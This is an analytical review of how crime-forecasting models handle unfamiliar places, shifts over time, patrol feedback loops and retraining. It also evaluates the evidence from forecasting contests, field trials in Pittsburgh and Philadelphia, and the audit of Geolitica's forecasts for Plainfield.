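A force can check how unfamiliar its city is to a model before it has any crime data to test the forecasts. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, developed a method for this, called the area of applicability. It marks the places where a model's cross-validated error should hold on average. The calculation has four steps:

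1. Put all the inputs on a common scale and multiply each by its importance in the model.
2. For each new place, find the most similar training place and measure the distance between their inputs.
3. Divide by the average distance between training places. The result is the dissimilarity index.
4. Compare the index with a cut-off based on the training data.

For example, a model might have two inputs, bars and vacant homes. Bars have a standard deviation of 3 and an importance of 2. The vacancy rate has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and an importance of 1. The new cell has 40 bars and 10% of its homes vacant, and the most similar training cell has 12 bars and 8% vacant. The weighted differences are 2 × 28/3, or 18.7, for bars and 1 × 2/2, or 1, for vacancy, so the distance is √(18.7² + 1²), or about 18.7. If the average distance between training cells is 2.7, the dissimilarity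 index is 18.7/2.7, or 6.9.

The analyst sets the cut-off by calculating the same index for the training places. *waywiser* (2023), which describes software for checking spatial models, sets it at the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If those percentiles are 0.1 and 0.3, the cut-off is 0.3 + 1.5 × 0.2, or 0.6. The cell with 40 bars is far outside the area of applicability. A cell with 5 bars and 9% vacancy is inside it, with an index of 0.19, because its nearest match has 5 bars and 8% vacancy.

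The cut-off depends on how the analyst divides the training data. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) explains that a place falls outside the model's area of applicability if it is more dissimilar to the training data than the places held out in cross-validation were. If each fold is a whole city, the held-out places differ more from the training data, so the cut-off rises. The cross-validation error then measures the error in unseen cities, which a police force importing a model needs to know.

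One unusual training cell can make a new place look similar to the training data. If a single cell in the training city had 38 bars, the cell with 40 bars would have an index of about 0.6 or less, even though the model's forecast for it would be based on almost no evidence. The CAST software therefore also counts how many training places lie within the cut-off distance. If the count is only one or two, the forecast may repeat an outlier.

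The area of applicability detects unfamiliar inputs but not a change in how inputs relate to crime. In the example of the two cities with opposite burglary patterns, every cell in city B has an exact match in city A, so the dissimilarity index is zero everywhere, yet the model trained in city A ranks city B's cells in reverse order of risk. The index also cannot detect differences in reporting, because it uses no crime records from the new city.

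A police force has to test the model on local crime records to detect a changed relation. A small sample can reveal a large failure: with 100 recorded crimes and many crime-free rows, an AUC near 0.65 has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the test can detect a model whose true AUC is 0.40. With 1,000 crimes, the margin is about 1.5 points, which is still larger than the one-point gain that gradient boosting in Halifax appeared to get from Toronto's records.

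## Tests of models as crime and recording change

Even in the city where a model was trained, conditions can come to differ from those in its training data. The amount of crime may rise or fall, hot spots may move, and police may change what they record. Patrols guided by the model's forecasts can also alter the records later used to train it.

Consider a city of four cells with one patrol, which the model sends to cell A:

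| Change | Crimes recorded in A, B, C, D | Hit rate of the patrol in A | Cell with most records | Cell that would have most crime without a patrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 6, 3, 1 | 50% | A | A |
| All crime falls by 40% | 6, 3.6, 1.8, 0.6 | 50% | A | A |
| A and C swap places | 3, 6, 10, 1 | 15% | C | C |
| Police stop recording half of A's crimes | 5, 6, 3, 1 | 33% | B | A |
| The patrol prevents six crimes in A | 4, 6, 3, 1 | 29% | B | A |

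After the 40% fall, the old model forecasts 20 crimes when only 12 occur, an overestimate of 67%. The ranking and the hit rate don't change, so the error matters only if the force uses the forecasts to decide how many officers it needs. When A and C swap places, the forecast total is correct, but the patrol goes to the wrong cell.

Retraining on the new records corrects both errors. But in the last two rows, retraining does harm because the retrained model sends the patrol to B instead of A, the riskiest cell.

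### How long hot spots last

Real falls in crime are seldom spread evenly across a city. Weisburd and Zastrow (2021), in *Crime Hot Spots*, note that recorded crime in Seattle fell by almost 25% between 1989 and 2002, and that 14% of the city's street segments (stretches of street between two intersections) accounted for the fall. On about 2% of segments, crime rose by almost 50% on average. Scaling down every forecast by the citywide fall would have made forecasts for those segments worse.

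Many hot spots nevertheless stay in the same places for years. In New York, crime reports fell by 19% between 2010 and 2020, but 1.38% of street segments produced a quarter of street crime in both years. Weisburd and Zastrow checked whether these were the same streets by following the worst ones in the Bronx. Almost half of the segments in the top group in 2010 were still in it in 2020, and another 45% had dropped only to the next group. Together, the two groups contained about 5.7% of the city's segments and produced half of its street crime.

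If streets moved at a steady rate, these figures mean that the worst streets left the top group at about 7% a year but left the two groups combined at only about 0.5% a year. A ranking therefore goes out of date faster if police patrol only the top 1% of streets than if they cover the top 6%. Connealy and Toman (2025) likewise found that Seattle's worst street-robbery hot spots, as a group, generally stayed in place.

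Some turnover in hot spots is due to chance. Suppose a street has a constant risk of three thefts a year, and analysts call any street with four or more a hot spot. The street qualifies in about 35% of years, so if it makes the list this year, it will probably drop off next year even though its risk has not changed. Rarer crimes and shorter periods produce more of this chance turnover.

### The pandemic

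Within weeks, the 2020 lockdowns changed where people spent their time, but bars, shops and offices stayed in the same locations. The pandemic was therefore an unusually clear test of models that had learned how places relate to crime.

*Hot spot stability and change during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Pearson, 2025) found that over 40% of the Cincinnati streets that were hot spots for assault and theft in 2018 and 2019 remained so during the pandemic. But 40–70% of all hot spots in 2020–21 were new, so a police force that kept patrolling from its old list would have missed them. Yim and Riddell found that commercial burglary in San Francisco declined in its original hot spots relative to elsewhere and spread across the city.

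The New York figures show much more stability, even though 2020 was a pandemic year there too. This may be partly because Weisburd and Zastrow counted all crime reports together, while Pearson analysed five offences separately. Separate counts are smaller, so chance alone would move more streets on and off the list. Some of Cincinnati's turnover would probably have happened without a pandemic.

A forecast can also stay accurate in such a period. In Greater London, a model of yearly crime in grid cells had a PAI of 2.84 on pre-pandemic data and 2.97 on pandemic data. The PAI depends on where crimes occur, not how many there are, so a citywide drop in crime would not have lowered it.

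### Old models tested on later years

In *Crime reduction through public healthcare*, Fässler and Moews (2026) predicted yearly crime rates in 32 London boroughs from deprivation, the age and ethnic make-up of residents, and referrals for mental health treatment. They trained a small decision tree on data from April 2017 to March 2019 and tested it on the following year. Its R² was 0.723, and its average error was about 10%. In an earlier check, apparently with only one year of training data, the R² was 0.579 and the average error was 12%.

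The researchers set aside a larger tree because it was hard to interpret, but it did better, with an R² of 0.815. It had 64 leaves, the same as the number of rows in two years of data on 32 boroughs, so it had evidently memorised every row. Memorising worked because boroughs change little from year to year. The R² also depends heavily on Westminster, whose very high crime rate accounts for about two thirds of the variation between boroughs.

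These tests can't show how quickly a model's accuracy declines, because each tree was tested only on the first year after its training. The data also end in March 2020, just as the pandemic began. The static model for Hull still forecast well after a gap of at least six months, but its inputs included each area's latest crime counts. Such a model can follow a moving hot spot as long as past counts still predict future ones in the same way.

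*Forecasting Crime with Deep Learning* (2018) trained a neural network on nine months of records and tested it on the next three, then moved forward in time, starting each new network from the previous one to keep the model up to date. The researchers argued that crime trends shift and old records become less relevant.

Apparently nobody has published a direct comparison of static and regularly retrained boosted trees on crime records. The closest one uses loans. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, trained XGBoost to predict defaults among 1.35 million loans and tested four policies on each year from 2010 to 2018. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual default rates:

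| Policy | Mean AUC | Mean calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Train once, on loans from before 2010 | 0.608 | 0.035 |
| Keep that model but rescale its probabilities every year | 0.608 | 0.026 |
| Retrain every year on the previous three years | 0.661 | 0.025 |
| Retrain or rescale only when an alarm sounds | 0.641 | 0.032 |

Rescaling improved the probabilities without changing the ranking, which makes it the right fix for a change in level. Only retraining improved the ranking. The static and yearly retrained models had the same training data in 2010, so the AUC gap between them started at zero. If the gap then widened steadily, its average of 0.053 implies that the static models fell behind by about 0.013 of AUC per year.

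That rate may not carry over to crime. The loan model had no input like a cell's latest crime count, which could have kept it partly up to date. Part of the gain from retraining may also have come from training on more loans rather than newer ones.

In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) train one model on the data up to each period, then test every model on every period. Each row of the resulting grid shows how one model's accuracy changes over time, so the same design would measure how much accuracy crime models lose. They applied it to neural networks for portraits, product reviews and scientific abstracts, and the networks that relied on the most localised features were the most accurate at first but declined fastest. Deep boosted trees that single out individual cells might decline in the same way, but that is a guess until someone runs this test on crime data.

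### Changes in recording rules

A change in how police record crime can look like a rise in crime. Inspectors estimate that police in England and Wales recorded 67% of reported violence in 2014 and 93.6% in 2023–25, which alone would produce 40% more records from the same number of reports. If one district improves its recording this much a year before its neighbour, 100 reports of violence in each will produce about 94 records in the first and 67 in the second, and a model trained on that year's records will show a false hot spot in the first district.

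Counting rules have changed as well. From 2018, when one offender had both harassed a victim and committed another offence, police in England and Wales generally had to record both. Since May 2023 they have generally recorded only the more serious one. Until May 2024, any count of crimes in the past year therefore mixed the two rules. A tree that had learned to split at "more than five in the past year" under the old rule was applying that threshold to counts recorded partly under the new one.

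In the United States, the FBI stopped accepting summary counts at the start of 2021 and asked police for a separate record of each incident. The new system counts both offences when a murder happens during a robbery, whereas the old rules counted only the murder. Departments that were not ready for the switch, including those of New York and Los Angeles, caused a bigger break in the data. The FBI's data for 2021 covered only about two thirds of the population, so national totals could be lower than in 2020 because departments were missing.

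A model trained on a city's own files avoids that gap but is still exposed to the software change behind it. Los Angeles police moved to a new records system in March 2024 to meet the FBI's requirement. *COVID-19 Aftermath & Crime Trends*, from the university project Inside LA Crimes, reports that the share of the city's crime in institutions and similar settings rose from 1.9% in 2021 to 25.7% in 2025. The project attributes this mainly to people's return to public places but accepts that reclassification may explain part of it. Data with a jump that large across a change of system are a poor basis for retraining until someone has compared how the two systems define a location.

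### When patrols feed the records

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the feedback loop with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, A and B:

1. Put a red ball in the urn for each past crime on record in A and a black ball for each one in B.
2. Draw a ball at random, put it back, and send the officer to the area of that colour.
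3. If the officer finds a crime there, add another ball of the same colour.
4. Repeat the next day.

Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If the urn starts with equal numbers of balls for A and B, B gains slightly more balls on average, so the officer goes to B slightly more often and finds more crime there. Crimes in A go unrecorded on days when the officer is in B. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets every patrol, although dividing patrols in proportion to the crime rates would give it about 52%.

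B can take a very long time to dominate the urn. Starting from 100 balls of each colour, the average growth rates imply that B would need about three trillion balls before it made up 90% of the urn. Forgetting old records makes this much faster. If each ball has a 1% chance of disappearing every day, B reaches 90% in a little over seven years on average growth. With only about ten balls left in the urn, chance could make either area dominate much sooner.

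The loop is also much weaker if residents report crimes whether or not an officer is there. Ensign and colleagues' formula gives these long-run results for the same two areas, provided that residents report crime at its true rate:

| Weight of crimes that patrols find | B's share of patrols |
|---|---|
| None | 52.4% |
| Half | 53.6% |
| 90% | 62.4% |
| All | 100% |

Feedback from police discovering crimes should be a serious problem for drug offences, because police mostly find these, but a small one for burglary, because victims mostly report it.

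The best-known simulation used drug offences. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared Oakland's police records with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Two clusters of neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them, while estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the drug records for every day of 2011. It would have exposed Black residents to targeted patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal.

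That result does not require feedback, since the algorithm reproduced the pattern in the records. To test feedback, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes observed in each cell on the days when the algorithm flagged it, and fed the extra crimes back in. The predicted gap between flagged and other cells grew. How far such a gap can grow depends on the model. With a simple past-count ranking, a flagged cell with ten crimes a month would settle at twelve recorded crimes. It would wrongly stay ahead of an unflagged cell with eleven, but it could not overtake one with thirteen.

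Critics objected that PredPol trained on crime reports rather than arrests, and that it did not predict drug crime. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the Oakland data included reports without an arrest, and that drug crime was the one offence with an independent survey for comparison. Lum also pointed out that the feedback loop would appear even if the estimates of drug use were wrong. These replies defend the mechanism, but the use of drug crime still limits what the Oakland results show about burglary forecasts, because patrols supply few burglary records.

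Semsar and colleagues simulated the feedback loop with real crimes in Baltimore for 300 days from January 2019. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, so two officers had a 75% chance. In four of the eight scenarios, the models also received the 40% of crimes that residents reported. Patrols assigned from a map of the past month's crime became racially unequal faster than those assigned by the other methods in five scenarios. Patrols assigned from a map of the past year's crime changed most slowly in four. This fits the urn model, in which forgetting speeds up the loop. The loop exaggerated whatever pattern it started from, which in some scenarios put more officers in white neighbourhoods.

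Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to discard some of the crimes that patrols find. If 90% of patrols go to A, the program drops 90% of the crimes officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. In simulations with the Oakland data, this brought patrols close to the shares that drug use would justify. However, the method discards most of the discovered records. It also can't correct for differences in the share of crime that residents report, because it treats their reports as accurate.

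### HunchLab's answer to feedback

Azavea argued in 2014 that forecasts based only on crime data become skewed once police act on them, because patrols prevent crimes in the flagged places. The company believed that adding other data, such as the locations of bars, would make HunchLab "more robust against this issue", but it had not yet published an evaluation.

A tree that splits on the number of bars can estimate the robbery risk without patrols when police patrol only a few of the cells it groups together. In a hypothetical set of 20 cells with three bars each, every cell would have ten robberies a year without patrols and six with them. If police patrol two of the cells, a forecast based on past counts predicts only six robberies for each of those two. The tree groups all 20 cells and predicts 9.6 for each, which is close to the risk without patrols. But a model that has learned that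 bars matter will tend to flag all 20 cells. Once police patrol them all, every count falls to six, and so does the tree's forecast.

HunchLab's list of possible inputs also included past police presence, taken from the GPS records of patrol cars. In principle, a tree could use this to estimate how much crime patrols prevent, but it would need data on similar cells that were patrolled different amounts for reasons unrelated to their risk. When patrols follow the forecasts, the most heavily patrolled cells are also the riskiest, so the tree may associate patrols with more crime. Randomly leaving a few flagged cells off the patrol list would break that link, but some risky places would then go without a patrol.

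Non-crime inputs help even less with crimes that patrols discover. If officers near bars record more drug offences, the tree raises its forecast around every bar, including bars no officer has visited. HunchLab's policy of leaving out arrests probably protected against that kind of feedback more than the extra inputs did.

### Retraining, recency weights and alarms

*Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes retraining on the full history from retraining on a sliding window, which discards old records. A short window follows change quickly but contains few crimes. Suppose the risk in a cell rises by 2% of its starting level each month. An average over the past w months lags behind by about w/2 months, so it is too low by about w percent. If the cell has λ crimes a month, chance adds a relative error of 1/√(λw). The window with the smallest expected squared error is:

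| Crimes in the cell per month | Best window |
|---|---|
| 20 | About 6 months |
| 0.5 | About 22 months |

Predictions for a busy shopping street and a quiet residential cell therefore need different lengths of crime history. A boosted model can use both if its inputs include crime counts over several periods, as HunchLab's baselines did. Police can also treat lasting and short-lived hot spots separately, as they did in a field trial in Pittsburgh.

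In Baltimore, the one-month map detected the smallest share of crimes in six of the eight scenarios. PredPol, which uses a long history but gives recent crimes more weight, detected the largest share in seven. The start of the simulation probably favoured models that use a long history. The models had complete records of crime before January 2019 but only detected or reported crimes afterwards, and by February the one-month map no longer used any of the complete records.

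Recency weights still involve a trade-off between speed and noise. If a record's weight halves every six months, the resulting average is about as noisy as one over a 17-month window, and its data are equally old on average. The weights do make the forecast smoother. With a fixed 12-month window, a burst of burglaries counts in full for a year and then drops out all at once, which can move a patrol even when current crime has not changed.

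Drift alarms save work by triggering retraining only when something seems to have changed. In the loan study, the alarm policy retrained once in nine years and used 73% fewer units than yearly retraining, counting five units for each retraining and one for each rescaling. It achieved about 60% of the gain in AUC. However, Rahman and Tabassum set the alarm's thresholds using data from all nine years, which nobody running a live system would have.

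An alarm that monitors only the inputs will miss relation shift, so a force also needs to monitor the hit rate. It needs about 560 burglaries to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in that rate from 25% to 20%. A city that records 6,000 burglaries in three years would take more than three months to reach that number. A hit-rate alarm will also sound if police change their recording software, so an analyst has to find the cause before retraining the model. Survey data or calls to the emergency line can help identify the cause, because a real fall in crime should appear there too.

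## Forecasting contests, field trials and audits of systems in use

A researcher who tests a model on old records can adjust it, even unintentionally, until it fits them. Contests and field trials prevent this because they test forecasts made before the events. The most useful baseline for comparison is a ranking of places by past crime.

### How much trees add to counting

*Mapping the Risk Terrain for Crime Using Machine Learning* (Wheeler and Steenbeek, 2020) forecasts robberies in Dallas for cells 200 feet wide. Its random forest of 500 trees greatly outperformed two standard methods, kernel density estimation and risk terrain modelling. The first spreads each past crime over its surroundings to make a smooth map. The second scores places by features such as nearby bars and, in this version, by who lives there. But the forest was only slightly better than ranking cells by their prior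 crime counts. *Recent Papers on Hot Spots of Crime in Dallas* (Wheeler, 2020) reports that this ranking also beats risk terrain modelling by a wide margin.

Even the forest's small lead may be partly due to how ties were scored. Wheeler and Steenbeek ranked cells with the same forecast in the worst possible order, with the fewest future robberies first. This hurts a ranking by past counts more, because whole numbers often tie and a forest's averages rarely do. If 100 cells had two past robberies each and a force could patrol 50 of them, the past-count ranking would be scored as if it had picked the 50 with the fewest future robberies.

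Wheeler and Steenbeek also trained a forest on map coordinates alone. It did worse than the full model but still predicted very well. Such a forest can only learn where past robberies happened, which helps explain why the full model improved so little on the counts of past robberies.

A recent study of Newark, New Jersey, found a much larger gap between trees and past counts. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana (2026), in *From Data to Action*, predicted whether police would record a crime in a 1,000-foot cell in a given month, using data from 2020 to 2023. They limited three of their models to ten components each, so that a person could follow the reasoning. The AUCs were:

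| Model | Assault and homicide | Theft | Vehicle theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| XGBoost | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Regression with ten inputs | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Score card with ten items | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Ten if-then rules | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Kernel density map | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Average of the past six months | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

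The explainable boosting machine is a boosted model that learns a separate curve for each input. For assault and homicide, all three ten-component models come within four points of it. For theft, the ten-rule model falls seven points short, while the regression and the score card each fall only one point short.

Much of the AUC in Newark comes from an easy distinction. One of the ten rules splits the training rows in half by "median age". Below the threshold, 0.4% of rows had an assault or homicide, and above it 18.2% did. Those shares imply an AUC of about 0.76 for this rule alone. The paper's variable list pairs its name for median age with the census code for total population, so the rule may actually separate nearly empty cells from inhabited ones. A six-month average of past crime cannot make that distinction for a rare crime, because an empty lot and a quiet street both average zero.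 The six-month average came much closer to XGBoost for vehicle theft, which occurred in 23% of the rows.

The Newark test probably also favoured the larger models. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana put 80% of the rows in training and 20% in testing, but do not say that the test rows came from later months. The share of rows with crime is almost the same in both parts, as it would be after a random split. The score card gives extra points to two cells identified by number, so the models could evidently learn that certain cells were dangerous. After a random split, they could have learned this partly from months that followed the test month, whereas the average used only the six months before it.

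### The Portland contest

The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, ran a contest to forecast future calls to the Portland police. It released records of calls from March 2012 onwards and closed entries on 28 February 2017. Each team could submit 20 forecasts, covering burglary, street crime, vehicle theft and all calls, for periods from one week to three months beginning on 1 March. Students, small teams and large businesses competed separately for up to $1.2 million.

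Each team drew its own grid and flagged between 0.25 and 0.75 square miles of a city covering about 148 square miles. The Institute scored the forecasts by the PAI and by an efficiency index, which compared the number of crimes in each team's flagged area with the most it could have captured on its own grid.

Ten entrants shared the 40 large-business prizes, according to the National Institute of Justice:

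| Entrant | PAI prizes | Efficiency prizes |
|---|---|---|
| PASDA | 9 | 0 |
| Team Kernel Glitches | 2 | 7 |
| CodiLime | 3 | 5 |
| Seven others | 6 | 8 |

PASDA was the only one of the top three to use trees. Its members describe their method in *Rotational grid, PAI-maximizing crime forecasts* (Mohler and Porter, 2017). They built two models for every category, a random forest and a sparse logistic regression, and chose between them using data from spring 2016. The forest's inputs were counts of each type of call over several past periods. At least three of the nine winning forecasts came from the forest and at least two from the regression.

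The two models did about equally well in the contest. The table shows the better one in five of the 20 categories:

| Forecast | Calls in the city | Calls in flagged cells | PAI | Better model and its lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary, two weeks | 41 | 2 | 28.7 | Regression, 14.3 |
| Burglary, three months | 268 | 8 | 17.6 | Forest, 0.1 |
| Street crime, one week | 629 | 99 | 92.8 | Regression, 1.1 |
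| Street crime, three months | 8,480 | 1,253 | 87.0 | Forest, 2.9 |
| All calls, three months | 55,744 | 5,570 | 58.8 | Forest, 1.9 |

The regression's lead of 14.3 in the first row amounts to a single burglary. PASDA flagged the smallest area allowed, 0.17% of the city, so each of the 41 burglaries was worth about 14 points. The models never differed by more than one burglary in any of the five burglary forecasts. Street crime gives a fairer comparison because the counts are large, and the lead there never exceeded about 3%.

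Rotating the grid to follow the streets helped more than the choice of model did, raising the forest's PAI for street crime from 78.8 to 85.0.

The software company CodiLime entered kernel density maps. Its subsidiary deepsense.ai explains in *Crime forecasting* that the maps used only past calls, giving more weight to recent ones and those from the same season. For all calls over three months, CodiLime's map had a PAI of 60.5 and PASDA's forest had 58.8. Flaxman, Chirico and colleagues, who competed as Team Kernel Glitches, also used kernel methods. On this evidence, trees were competitive in Portland but had no clear advantage over good smoothing.

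Some of the prizes depended on luck, because Portland had only 20 burglary calls in the first week of March. CodiLime predicted the location of one of them, which its team attributed to luck, and did not win. Eight small teams tied for the efficiency prize in that category, and four students tied on both scores.

### A rerun after the contest

*Learning to rank spatio-temporal event hotspots* (Mohler, Porter and colleagues, 2020) later used the Portland data to test CrimeRank, a form of boosting designed for patrol lists. CrimeRank is trained to put the cells with the most crime on the list, whereas ordinary boosting is trained to reduce the error in every cell. Suppose a force can patrol 200 cells, and a cell with three crimes ranks 201st, just behind a cell with one. Swapping them would cover two more crimes, so the next tree pushes the first cell up and the second down. Swapping two cells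 already on the list would not change the number of crimes covered, so such pairs have no effect on the next tree.

The PAIs for the three-month forecasts were:

| Method | Street crime | All calls |
|---|---|---|
| CrimeRank, with rotated cells | 100.6 | 64.5 |
| CrimeRank | 91.6 | 61.5 |
| PASDA's contest entry | 87.0 | 58.8 |
| Regression | 84.2 | 57.5 |
| Boosted trees with a standard ranking goal | 80.9 | 57.8 |
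| Random forest | 68.7 | 19.4 |
| Kernel density map | 58.3 | 36.3 |

This was not a blind test, since the answers had been public for years. CrimeRank could also place its cells anywhere on the map, while the methods in the lower rows apparently had to keep to a fixed grid, so the table does not separate the benefit of the boosting from that of the movable cells. It has no past-count baseline either. (Mohler co-founded PredPol, which sells crime forecasts.)

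The later random forest scored 19.4 for all calls, while PASDA's contest entry, also a random forest, scored 58.8. The rotating grid added only about two points in that category, so it cannot explain the gap. The inputs are a likelier cause. The contest forest used counts over a few long periods, while the later one used 52 separate weekly counts, most of them presumably zero. Kernel maps varied less, from 36.3 here to CodiLime's 60.5. How a team prepared its data evidently mattered more than which family of methods it chose.

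### What Portland leaves out

The contest could not test how models handle the worst outliers, because the Institute excluded calls from twelve addresses, including three police precincts, the sheriff's office and seven hospital sites. Police often record incidents at addresses like these by default. Excluding them was sensible in a contest about street patrols, but a force that buys forecasting software has to do this cleaning itself.

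Predicting calls also differs from predicting recorded crime. The street-crime category included disturbances, vice and reports of gunfire, whether or not officers later recorded an offence. Scores based on calls avoid the errors police make when turning a report into a crime record, but they still omit victims who never call.

The Portland contest offers some evidence on how forecasts age. PASDA's PAI for street crime was 92.8 over one week and 87.0 over three months, and its PAI for all calls hardly changed. Forecasts of common events therefore stayed useful for at least three months without new data. The contest was too short to show what happens after a year or two.

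### Ten methods in Pittsburgh

Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, compared ten methods, none of them a tree ensemble, before choosing one for real patrols. They tested each method on three years of past data, forecasting serious violent crime a week ahead in 500-foot cells and retraining the models as they went. They scored the share of crime that fell inside the flagged area as that area grew from zero to 1% of the city, about as much as police can patrol.

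The average number of violent crimes in each cell over the previous 12 months scored highest, at 1.31. The three neural networks scored 1.23, a kernel density map scored 1.06, and a self-exciting point process that used only past violent crimes scored 0.87. The researchers found that the extra complexity of the other models did not improve accuracy over the first 3% of the city.

Two of the networks differed only in that one also received crime counts from the eight surrounding cells. Both scored 1.23, so the neighbouring counts did not improve the patrol list. Few studies test this directly, but the result covers only neural networks and violent crime in one city.

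About 70% of the cells selected using the 12-month average were flagged every week, so patrols would rarely have gone anywhere new. For the trial, Fitzpatrick and colleagues therefore used the average to pick half of the hot spots, which they called chronic. They picked the other half, the temporary hot spots, using a neural network that predicted where violence would rise above its usual level.

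The trial ran for a year from November 2017. The researchers divided each of the city's six police zones into two halves, and every week one half received extra patrols while the other served as the control. Both halves had predicted hot spots, but police saw only those in the half they were to patrol. The results were:

| Hot spots | Violent crimes without extra patrols | With extra patrols | Change |
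|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic | 80 | 61 | −24% |
| Temporary | 15 | 10 | −33% |
| All | 95 | 71 | −25% |

Fitzpatrick and colleagues report that the overall fall is statistically significant, but their margin of error looks too narrow. They used ordinary regression on about 360,000 cell-weeks. This method assumes that crime varies equally in every cell, but it varied much more in the hot spots than in the quiet cells that made up most of the data. If the two totals, 95 and 71, vary as rare events usually do, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 45% to a rise of 2%. The patrols probably reduced violence, but the evidence is weaker than they report. The difference of five crimes in the temporary hot spots is too small to support any conclusion.

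### HunchLab in Philadelphia

The main field trial of a boosted-tree system took place in Philadelphia with HunchLab. Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, randomly assigned 20 police districts to four conditions:

- **Awareness.** Officers learned at roll call which cells the software had flagged.
- **Marked car.** A marked patrol car concentrated on the flagged cells.
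- **Unmarked car.** Plain-clothes officers did the same in an unmarked vehicle.
- **Control.** Police worked as usual and had no access to the software.

One three-month phase dealt with property crime and another with violent crime. In the property phase, marked cars were associated with a 31% reduction in the expected number of crimes in the predicted cells, and a 40% reduction in the eight hours after the patrol. The other two responses produced no meaningful reduction. Some violent crime results showed increases, but the counts were extremely low.

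The 31% reduction is very uncertain because the crime counts were low. At a typical HunchLab forecast of 0.02 crimes per cell per shift, a cell patrolled for one shift a day would have fewer than two crimes in three months. If crimes had fallen from 100 to 69, chance alone would leave a range of 6% to 49% for the true reduction. If they had fallen from 50 to about 35, the range would include no effect. Differences between districts would widen both ranges, because the trial had only 20 districts. Ratcliffe and colleagues acknowledge that the small cells limited the trial's statistical power, and think the reductions were probably too small to affect property crime across a whole district.

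HunchLab built a separate model for each crime type and logged which inputs each model relied on. Those log files were no longer available when Ratcliffe and colleagues wrote their paper, because Azavea had sold the product to ShotSpotter. It is therefore impossible to check whether the trees combined bars, weather and time of day in useful ways or mostly repeated past counts. The trial tested the product as it was before the sale.

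### Why a fall in crime does not measure accuracy

Philadelphia tried three police responses to crime forecasts, and only one seemed to reduce crime. All three used the same forecasting software, so the difference must have come from the patrols or from chance.

A trial can even favour the worse forecast. In this invented example, two forces flag the same number of cells:

| | Force X | Force Y |
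|---|---|---|
| Crimes in flagged cells without patrols | 100 | 40 |
| Share that patrols prevent | 10% | 30% |
| Crimes after patrols | 90 | 28 |

Force Y would report a percentage fall three times as large, although force X correctly forecast two and a half times as much crime. Scoring the forecasts by the crimes left after the patrols is no better, because it counts every crime an officer prevents as a miss.

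The control cells are more informative. In Pittsburgh, the hot spots that police were not told about had about 12 times as much violent crime as the average cell. Those chosen by the 12-month average had about 21 times as much, and those chosen by the neural network had about four times as much. A lower figure was to be expected for the network because its task was to find unusual rises. These results test forecasts of unseen events, with little distortion from patrols, since control cells received only about 15% as many proactive patrols as treated ones.

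A trial that compares two forecasting methods has to use both to choose cells in the same place and period. Mohler et al. (2015) did this with a self-exciting point process and a dedicated crime analyst. The point process predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analyst. No published trial seems to have compared a tree ensemble with past counts in this way.

### The Plainfield audit

In 2023 The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, compared forecasts by Geolitica (formerly PredPol) for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes later reported to the police and found that very few matched. PredPol's published algorithm is a self-exciting point process, so the audit is not evidence about tree ensembles, but critics could apply the same check to them.

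A low match rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. Consider a town of 670 cells, in which the software flags 30 cells in each of two shifts a day. Assume that the 30 cells with the most past crime contain a quarter of new crimes. The share of flags followed by a crime would be roughly:

| Method | Town with 250 crimes a year | Town with 1,000 crimes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Random cells | 0.05% | 0.2% |
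| Cells with the most past crime | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| A forecast that catches every crime | 1.1% | 4.6% |

A match rate as low as 0.5% would beat chance in both towns. In the first, it would be ten times the rate for random cells and better than past counts. In the second, a list of past hot spots would do twice as well. An auditor therefore needs to know how many crimes of the predicted type occurred and how many cells the software flagged, and should score a past-count list on the same shifts.

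The match rate does describe what officers experience. Even in the second town, a patrol that followed a perfect forecast would find no crime at more than 95% of its stops. Mohler and Porter warn that false alarms can make officers less willing to follow forecasts. This is a practical objection to any system that predicts rare crimes in small cells and short periods.

### Which failures these tests can detect

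Live tests are good at detecting overfitting, which would appear as a drop in score between development and live use. The Portland contest ranked teams only on live scores, so its results show that some tree models forecast well, but not how much accuracy they had lost since development.

Some errors persist in crime records, such as those caused by a district's low reporting rate. Blind contests and randomized patrol trials cannot reveal these errors unless the researchers also measure crime another way, for instance with a victim survey.

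These studies provide little evidence on whether a model trained in one city works in another. The Portland and Pittsburgh models were trained on data from the city where they were tested, and the published account of the Philadelphia trial does not compare local and imported models. Neither the Portland nor the Pittsburgh study shows how a model declines without retraining, because the first covers only three months and Pittsburgh's researchers kept retraining their models. A police force could measure this decline with few extra resources by keeping a frozen copy of its model, running it alongside the retrained version and a list of cells ranked by past crime counts, and scoring all three each month on cells that received no extra patrols.
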